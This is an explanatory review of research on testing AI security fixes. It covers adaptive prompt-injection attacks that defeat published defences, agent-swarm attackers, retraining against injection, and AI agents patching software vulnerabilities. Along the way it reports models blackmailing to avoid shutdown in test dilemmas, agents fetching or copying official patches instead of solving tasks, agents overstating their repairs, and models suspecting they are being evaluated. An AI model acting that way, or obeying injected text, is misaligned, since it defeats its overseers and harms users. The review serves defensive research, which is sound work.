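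But nobody has published *s* for the sandbox scenarios, and it could be high. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that it acted on that possibility. The effect might even be the opposite, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may be less careful about what it attacks.

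Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Counting the transcripts in which a model writes about being tested misses awareness that it doesn't express, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. But as cheema points out, the company gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Comparing runs of the same scenario in which the model seems to suspect a test with runs in which it doesn't would give a first estimate, though something the model did earlier in a run may also make it seem suspicious.

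## Experiments that attacked published defences again

A test can deliver every attack and score every result correctly, yet still make a fix look better than it is if nobody tried to get around that fix. Several groups of researchers have looked for this problem by attacking other researchers' published defences again, using methods designed for each one.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The early re-examinations concerned adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting such images, drawn from the first seven papers on the subject, and evaded all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker designed the images to fool both the classifier and the detector, every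 attack succeeded, with only about 10% more alteration than was needed to fool the classifier alone.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke seven of the nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by calculating how the classifier's output changes as each pixel changes. The seven defences disrupted this calculation but did not eliminate the adversarial examples, which the researchers found by other means.

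By 2020, people who proposed defences often tried adaptive attacks on them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defences they examined, even though the creators of those defences had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

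These counts do not show what share of all defences would fail. But Carlini and Wagner took the first papers to appear, and the 2018 study covered defences from a single conference, so the results do not come from deliberately picking easy targets. One approach, adversarial training, still holds up in tests, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). In adversarial training, developers train a classifier on attacks against it. This makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, works poorly for large models and does not protect against kinds of attack that the training left out.

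### Twelve defences for language models

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences, including detectors, warnings in the prompt and retraining, and optimised a string of text against each. The attacks succeeded in more than half of 100 test cases for every defence. On one agent, retraining had cut the ordinary attack's success rate from 56% to 12%, but the optimised attack still succeeded more than half the time. A trained detector that had flagged 61% of the ordinary attacks flagged only 1% of the optimised ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

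Zhan and colleagues used two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and assumed that the attacker could read the parameters of both the agent and the defence. Outsiders can't read the parameters of most commercial products, so the study didn't show whether attackers with less access could beat defences on stronger models.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on 12 defences. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The defences belong to four families, including prompting, training and filtering. The prompting defences are spotlighting, which marks untrusted text; prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text; and RPO, which adds text optimised to resist jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate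 filters.

The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and reports an attack if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and reports an attack if any tool call appears in both runs.

For the defences they tested in AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues had a language model write attacks, observe what the agent did, and write new ones. A second model rated each attempt's progress from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 scenarios. The table compares the share of scenarios in which the search succeeded with the share in which AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded.

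| Defence | Model | Standard attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
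| MetaSecAlign | Its own retrained Llama | 2% as published, 5% here | 96% |

Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly affected even the standard attack on this model, so a static test would have raised doubts about them. A static test would have misled a developer about MELON, PIGuard and MetaSecAlign. PIGuard was the most resistant, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

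The search was less successful against GPT-5 Mini. It succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompt-based defences add no robustness. This fits the Gemini results, but spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini. The researchers expect a larger budget to raise the success rate, which is plausible but untested.

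The researchers trained an attacking model by trial and error against most of the other defences. It succeeded on every request in a test of Circuit Breakers and in every case they tried with StruQ. They could also redirect a model protected by Data Sentinel to the attacker's task, which it performed about as well as an undefended model would.

More than 500 people also attacked these systems in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Both the competitors and the automated search attempted 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded on each. This compares a single run of the search with the combined efforts of up to several hundred people. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on about 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

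The competition's success rates per attempt are harder to interpret. In the one task used to test MELON, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning was 11.1% without the defence and 0.4% with it. But in the PromptGuard task, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with the filter on. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or the same people put different amounts of effort into them, rather than because the filter helped the attackers.

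A later retest found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static and best adaptive attack on each of several defences, using a model with 4 billion parameters. The average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that were strongest against static attacks, which included PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues used different models and attacks, so neither set of figures is the true success rate for a defence.

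### Attacks developed for a particular model

A new model trained to resist injection is also a fix, and researchers can attack it again in the same way. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but CAISI's new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

CAISI's testers developed these attacks for office tasks, such as handling email and calendars, but they also worked well in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the environment where a victim's agent works. But the model tested is old, and newer ones resist injection far better.

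The closest recent equivalent is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. The researchers report that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then attacked several models with a group of 16 AI agents, which worked in pairs, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent could test 20 attacks per scenario, for a total of 320. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which at least one attack worked.

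| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

A developer who had tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attacker would have seen a perfect result. The stronger attacker focused on promising approaches sooner and was better at wording instructions to avoid suspicion. Tramèr and colleagues had thought that people would always have to tailor adaptive attacks to each defence, but AI agents can now do much of that work.

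Kurakin and colleagues measured the 34% using harmless actions that had nothing to do with the user's request, such as logging a set of health readings while the agent was booking a tutoring session. They wanted to test whether a model ignores stray instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that logs the readings might still refuse to send out a password, and they had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so the 34% does not show how often attackers could steal files.

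### Adapting and merely repeating

Some of the success over 320 attempts may come from repetition alone, and some from learning. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark paper presented at ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, separates the two effects. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, with five contests for each combination of attacker, defender and scenario, or 945 in all. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could see how its earlier attempts had gone, while the defending model started each round with no memory of earlier ones.

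After one round, attackers had succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues has slightly higher final rates, up to 19.0%, which the full paper revises.)

In a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts with attackers that could not. Both had 15 attempts per contest. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while the others won none in 540 attempts. Three scenarios is a small sample, but a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance. Testing with repeated attempts but no feedback would have suggested that the models were safe, at least in these scenarios.

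The study also includes an adaptive retest of a simple fix, a paragraph telling the defending model to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attackers' success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%, but the effect varied by weakness. In two scenarios where attackers claimed false authority, their wins fell from 23 of 90 contests to none. In a scenario where the model had to protect a password, attackers won 18 of 45 contests both before and after the fix.

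Saved attacks were a poor substitute for new ones. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences, the sequences worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally succeeded against, but in only 12% on the other two models. A developer who tested a new model with attacks saved from a different one could mistake the low success rate for robustness. How well saved attacks transfer also depends on which model they came from. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on every other model at rates of 44% to 81%. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus.

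### How strong a test attacker should be

The attackers in these experiments had information that most real attackers lack. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program each filter's confidence score, and Kurakin and colleagues' agents saw how the model responded to every attempt. A scammer who emails a stranger usually doesn't learn what the stranger's assistant did. Dziemian and colleagues describe the success rates in their competition as an upper bound for attacks of that kind, because participants knew more than most real attackers would.

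There is also evidence that limited access to the target model makes attacks harder. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Even when their program could query GPT-5 directly, its average success rate was only about 5%, compared with 45% on a small Qwen model. They conclude that having to query the actual target is still a meaningful barrier for attackers.

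Nasr and colleagues reply that evaluators should assume an attacker who knows the defence and spends considerable resources, as they would elsewhere in computer security. Their own attacks often needed few resources. Where the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The search could also succeed without information about how the defence worked. With MELON protecting a Llama model, it did so in 76% of scenarios, compared with 95% when it had the paper and code.

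Lack of feedback is also less of an obstacle when anyone can buy the product. The scammer can open an account with the same email assistant, see how it responds to test messages, and then send the finished message to other people. CAISI's results suggest that such a message could work on tasks the scammer has never seen, and the replays by Jain and colleagues suggest that it should be developed on the same model. A test of a widely sold assistant should therefore give the attacker plenty of feedback. For a company's internal system, with an undisclosed model and no public access, the same test would probably overstate the risk from outsiders.

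Testers can use more than one kind of attacker. Kurakin and colleagues varied the attacker's ability and what it could see. For example, when Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it succeeded in 8% of scenarios if it could read the target's reasoning and in none if it could not. With results for several levels of access and several budgets, a product's owner can pick those closest to the attackers they expect and see what may happen as attackers get better models.

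### Defences in combination

Most of these experiments tested one defence on one model, while a commercial product may combine a trained model, several filters, limits on each account and staff who watch for abuse. Multiplying the layers' miss rates makes such a product look too safe, because it assumes that the layers miss attacks independently, and an attacker who can test against the whole product will look for inputs that every layer misses. For three layers that each miss 10% of attacks, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of only one in a thousand. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept succeeding against several filters combined. They still consider filters useful because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

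There is little published evidence on complete products. In one experiment, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service with its outer defences switched on. Their agents succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts, while an older open-source attack succeeded in 2. Six of 80 is far below the 97% in the table above, but the attacker was weaker, the scenarios were different and the budget was smaller, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the outer defences. The difference between 6 and 2 could also be due to chance. A better test would run the same attacker on the same scenarios with the outer defences on and off.

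### When an adaptive attack fails

Nasr and colleagues agree that no finite number of attacks can prove a defence secure. In their view, the most an evaluator can do is try hard to break it and fail. One genuine success refutes a claim that attacks never work, but a failure is evidence for the defence only if the attack had a reasonable chance of succeeding.

*RAISED* (2026) proposes a way to retrain agents against injection and reports trying a published adaptive attack that learns from a score. For most combinations of model and defence, the score never rose above zero, so the attack program could not tell a better attempt from a worse one. The paper states that a failed run is not evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to static attacks instead of reporting a 0% success rate for the adaptive one.

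Nasr and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence spend some time trying to break it by hand, and make it easy for others to do the same. Outsiders can find attacks that a defence's creators miss, as happened with the 13 image defences broken in 2020, whose creators had tested them.

A developer can also measure how much more work a fix makes for an attacker. The search by Nasr and colleagues beat the undefended Llama 3.3 70B in every scenario, with a median of 14 attempts. It beat MetaSecAlign, the retrained version, in 96% of scenarios, with a median of 37. The 23 extra attempts would hardly discourage an attacker who can automate them, but they might matter if each attempt required a new account or risked alerting the operator.

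### Defences that limit what the system can do

After so many failures, some researchers have stopped relying on the model to recognise attacks and instead use ordinary code to limit what a deceived model can do. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine ways of preventing a model from revealing secrets, using an attack program that adapted over hundreds of rounds. All the defences that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only application code that checked each reply before the user received it held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are a favourable case for this kind of check because the developer knew which ones to look for. It would be much harder to write code that checks the email assistant's output and distinguishes an invoice the user wants to forward from one a scammer wants forwarded.

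CaMeL, a design for agents, addresses that problem by controlling actions. The system plans its steps from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. As it carries out the plan, it labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it, and ordinary code checks the labels before every tool call. If the user asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, the plan contains no step that sends anything. The scammer's message might still put a false sentence into the summary, but it couldn't make the assistant forward invoices.

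*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects the published results for such designs. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It also used nearly three times as much text, making it more expensive to run. Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

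These figures come mainly from static attacks, the same kind of evidence that made the 12 defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues therefore attacked Progent again, on an agent running on a small Qwen model. Progent cut the standard attacks' average success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to beat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They say the result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat, but does not prove it. They tried only one handwritten template, and it may have been a weak attack, since it did no better than the standard ones.

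Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their study because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. This is a strong point in favour of these designs, but only for tasks that the system can plan in advance. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the landlord's latest email requests, the plan has to depend on the email, and anyone who can forge a message from the landlord can influence what the assistant does. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing on such tasks.

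The labels can also be wrong from the start. Most of these systems trust whatever the user types, so a scammer can get past the labelling by persuading the user to paste a block of text into the request.

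## Experiments on whether a fix covers more than the original attack

If the developer of the email assistant retrains its model on the scammer's message, the developer can find out whether the model has learned anything more general only by testing it on attacks not used in the training. Researchers have run such tests on retrained models and on software patches written by AI agents.

### Retraining on thousands of attacks

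Developers often harden an agent against prompt injection by running automated attack tools against it, saving every attack that works and training the model on the collection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a November 2026 study that compared two such collections. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33% and produced 4,282.

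The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that were not used to train either. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks, the larger collection, had the weaker defence. The most successful attack against it worked on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a technique that works, it tends to reuse it on task after task. Both tools include a check meant to force variety, but it compares wording, and RL-Hammer's creators had reported that their tool could pass it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of rewordings may learn to resist only the few techniques behind them. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped adding much variety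 early on. This explains why training on 7,132 attacks might work no better than training on 4,282, but it is less clear why it would work worse.

The test was also small, and the gap between 19 and 11 out of 40 could be chance (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* of about 0.11). The researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them when the model was unprotected, so neither percentage is an estimate for ordinary tasks. One of the four setups they ran did not show the pattern. The study is therefore weak evidence that a larger collection does harm, but better evidence that the number of attacks in a training set is a poor guide to the protection it gives.

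Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, collect other cases in which narrow training failed to protect against other attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, an earlier paper from the same three universities, reports that adding attacks clustered on two templates to the training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Another case comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5. Training to recognise injections in tool results made early versions of the model more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. If the email assistant had the same weakness, it might ignore the scammer's email when it opened the inbox itself but obey the same email when the user pasted it into the chat.

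Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI have the same worry about their own training data. They write in *GPT-Red* that collections of attacks are limited in size, so models can quickly overfit to the patterns in them. They want an attacking model to produce different kinds of attack even when the goal and setting stay the same.

The remedy in the November study is a system called PIPETTE. It groups working attacks by technique and gives the attack tool a bonus whenever it succeeds in a way that is new to it. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. This check is meant to work even when the agent doesn't recognise an attack, because attackers cannot change what the user asked for, however they reword their messages.

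Standard attacks succeeded against PIPETTE-trained agents in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that kept revising their injections for about 250 tries hijacked up to 10% of the same 40 tasks. PIPETTE changes both the attacks in the training set and what the agent learns to do about them, so these results can't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of attacks alone.

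### Counting techniques as well as successes

An attack success rate can fall while every technique still works in at least one case. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of three defences from the last section, MELON, PIGuard and spotlighting. The test counted each distinct combination of attack method, setting and consequence as one vulnerability. The defences removed 18.8%, 12.5% and 7.3% of these vulnerabilities respectively, but none reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

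A fix's coverage matters because an attacker needs only one working technique. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands a determined attacker limited to techniques of class *c*. If the attacker can use any class, the model's resistance is at most the lowest *R*(*c*). A tester who tries only some of the classes can miss the lowest value and so overestimate this limit, possibly by a lot.

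Even an adaptive attacker can fail to explore a class of attacks fully. In an example from Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model withstood it in only 36% of the same scenarios. The general attacker could also have used that technique, but evidently had not explored it fully.

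Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting results for each class of technique alongside the overall success rate. The email assistant's developer could then see when a fix had blocked one class but not another. The results still depend on how the attacks are classified, and their list of six classes and 34 techniques is only one way to do it. The results also don't cover techniques that nobody has catalogued.

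### When training on the test improves only the test

A similar problem arises when models misbehave without being attacked. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train its models not to do this. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

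The researchers first tried to fix the misbehaviour by training the model on cases like those in the test. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and kept responses in which the model did not misbehave. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a training set almost three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

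This kind of training nearly eliminated the problem on the original test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that received the broader training described next.

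For the broader approach, the researchers used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations give the model no incentive to misbehave and no tools to misuse. Training on three million tokens of them produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

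Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, but think it fails when the test represents a much broader weakness. A developer who trains on test-like cases can also no longer use the test to detect that broader weakness. The email assistant's developer would face this problem after training on every saved attack. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and their audits cover a finite set of situations.

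Some trained fixes also work on tests they weren't developed on. Anthropic had Claude search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude could measure its progress on some public benchmarks but never saw others. For all ten problems, it found methods that improved scores on the benchmarks it could see, and the best methods also worked on the withheld ones. They remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large as those Claude had worked with. Because the withheld benchmarks measured the same ten problems, the results are evidence that a fix can transfer, for instance, from one test of deception to another, but not that it protects against unrelated failures.

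### Losing a trained fix

A model can also lose what it has learned when it is trained further. Companies often do this to adapt a released model to their own purposes, a step called fine-tuning. TechInformed reports that Microsoft researchers used a small amount of fine-tuning to make 15 open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, less likely to refuse harmful requests. The effect extended to kinds of harmful request that the training had not included.

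The researchers set out to remove the refusals, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary fine-tuning removes them by accident. It also concerns models that people can download and modify, whereas users of an online chatbot can't normally change its parameters. Microsoft's researchers recommend testing safety as well as ability whenever a team adapts a model, but they do not conclude that safety training is useless.

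Other kinds of further training can leave a fix in place or even strengthen it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. This was a mild test, because that stage was also meant to make the model less harmful. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks. The email assistant's developer should therefore repeat the retest after any later training, even training unrelated to security.

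### Patches for ordinary software

The clearest measurements come from conventional programs, because testers can run a program on thousands of inputs and check for crashes automatically. For past vulnerabilities, they can also compare a new patch with the one the developers wrote.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and had AI agents repair them. They ran each proof of concept ten times on the repaired program to see whether it still crashed. They then ran the project's existing tests, and after those the new tests the maintainers had added with their own fix.

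| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' new tests. Almost every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests were little help in telling good patches from bad ones.

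A bug in the programming language PHP illustrates the difference. PHP's range() function builds a list of values between two endpoints. For some mixtures of inputs, it crashed because it treated a non-text value as text. PHP's developers corrected the condition that decides how to treat the inputs. A more defensive patch would leave that condition alone and report an error just before the crash if either input was not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch rejects calls that PHP deliberately accepts, such as range(9.9, '0'), which mixes a number with a number written as text. The test that the developers added with their fix catches this error.

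For the 62 bugs in Go programs, the proof-of-concept exploit was a short, readable program. Showing it to the agent raised the share of crashes stopped from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. An AI agent may use the proof of concept mainly to work out what to block, whereas a developer needs it to reproduce the vulnerability.

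A patch can fail the maintainers' tests even if it fixes the vulnerability. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tests can also encode the location of the root cause and the developers' preferred way of fixing it. *PatchEval* (2025), a similar benchmark, revised some of its tests in July 2026 because they required a particular fix and rejected other valid ones. Some of the patches that failed in the study by Le and colleagues may therefore have been secure but different from what the maintainers wanted.

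### Answers hidden in the test setup

In separate case studies, Le and colleagues caught agents finding existing fixes instead of working out their own. One agent with web search read the bug report and made four web requests, the last of which retrieved the maintainers' patch. Another had the project's full version history, where it found an earlier fix for a related bug and copied it almost line for line, as a human developer might reasonably have done. A third could read a configuration file that gave the location of the official patch, and it submitted changes identical to that patch.

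These patches may be good enough for someone who only wants the bug fixed. But the results can't be used to predict how the agent would handle a new vulnerability, for which no official patch exists. The test setup could also be unfair to an agent. One agent wrote a correct fix and added a test to a file that the maintainers' test also changed. The changes conflicted, and the test program recorded a failure. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests asking vendors of patching tools whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history, and how they counted errors in the test program.

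An agent may also remember an official fix from its training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, compared agents' patches for 300 older vulnerabilities with the original developers' patches. On average, about 25% of the agents' patches were so similar to the originals that the researchers classed them as probably memorised. For their benchmark, they moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same programs and rewrote the surrounding code so that the old patch would no longer fit.

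### Variants and normal behaviour in the same test

*PatchBench* tests separately whether a patch blocks variants of the original attack and whether it preserves the program's normal behaviour. To find variants, Shen and colleagues used software to generate many altered inputs and kept those that triggered the same flaw. Their more productive method found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability. To check normal behaviour, they gave the patched program harmless inputs and compared its output with that of a version containing a manually checked reference fix. They also ran the project's own tests.

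OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 11 agents. Its patches stopped the original exploit in 97.2% of the 213 tasks and all the variants in 81.7%. They stopped all the variants and preserved normal behaviour in only 59.2% of the tasks. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

The researchers chose difficult cases, in which the cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so these rates don't apply to all bugs. They were looking for the kind of error that an agent made in mruby, a version of the Ruby language. The compiler prepared some function calls incorrectly, which caused a crash later, when the program ran. The agent added a check at the point of the crash. Similar calls could still crash elsewhere, and some inputs that had crashed before now gave wrong results without any warning.

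*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), a study by the password-manager company 1Password, found even lower success rates. It used six serious vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training. Fixing each one required changes in several places. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 6,480 patches under various conditions. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the results, excluding 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

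| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile because they blocked a path to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often neutralised certain characters in the user's input before the input reached an unsafe component. A sound fix would replace that component with a restricted one.

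The 26% rate of clean fixes is probably lower than a careful team would get. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the right fix. The rate was 15% with those prompts and 31% with prompts that contained only correct information. The two models also graded the patches, and people reviewed cases where the models disagreed, so some errors that both models made may have gone unnoticed. After publication, the company received feedback that its constraints may have held the agents back, and it says it will study stronger verification next.

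### Attackers who can read the patch

Variants generated by software can miss what a determined attacker would find. Heldt and colleagues (discussed in the first section) also had AI agents take turns attacking and repairing the same programs in five software environments. The attacker could read each repair. The defender changed the code first in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them.

The 115 attacker wins may not all have been against working patches, because the attacker also won when a repair broke the program or would not build. The researchers reviewed only five of the rounds in detail. The rounds also followed on from one another, so a defender could lose several to the same weakness. But in one of the reviewed rounds, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original exploit, and the attacker then read the repair and found a way around it.

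The agents' judgement of their own repairs was not reliable enough to replace testing. In the same study, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 graded attempts on non-public vulnerabilities, but nine of those repairs received less than full marks.

### The same weakness in other projects

Even a complete patch protects only the program that receives it. Dong and colleagues, who used published vulnerabilities to find new ones in related AI software, also measured how often the same patterns recur. Among the vulnerabilities with public details, 11 in seven projects let an attacker make a server request an address the attacker chose. Another nine, in five projects, involved loading a model file unsafely. Variants can also recur within a single project. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building agents, had more than 17 variants of one database flaw in different modules.

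Searching for copies of the faulty code would miss many of these variants. LLaMA-Factory, a program for training models, could load a malicious file from a user-supplied location. A similar program, ms-swift, had the same weakness but reached the unsafe step by running a separate command, so the code looked different. The researchers' agents started from eight known vulnerabilities, searched 20 projects, and reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were genuine. The researchers chose targets that resembled the original projects, so the results don't measure what share of all vulnerabilities have variants elsewhere.

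Products that share a language model have a similar problem. If the developer of the email assistant adds a warning to its system prompt, that warning doesn't protect a calendar assistant built on the same model.

### Damage to normal use

Retraining can interfere with legitimate work, as the Protect AI detector did. According to Zorz, the usual training can teach an agent to give up as soon as it reads anything that resembles an attack, so the attack fails but the user's task goes unfinished too. A scammer could then disable the agent by sending a message that looks like an attack.

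*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* uses three measures: the attack success rate, the share of user tasks the agent completes while under attack, and the share it completes when nobody is attacking. The last two can differ widely. An assistant that discards any suspicious email would do well on a clean inbox, but would fail the user's task if a scammer had hidden an instruction in a message the user needed.

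Training can reward the defending model both for resisting the attack and for completing its original task, as Wallace and colleagues do. PIPETTE does not seem to have made its agents too cautious to complete ordinary tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks (64.95%), compared with 60 (61.86%) for the original. The increase is too small to count as an improvement, but there is no sign of a serious loss.

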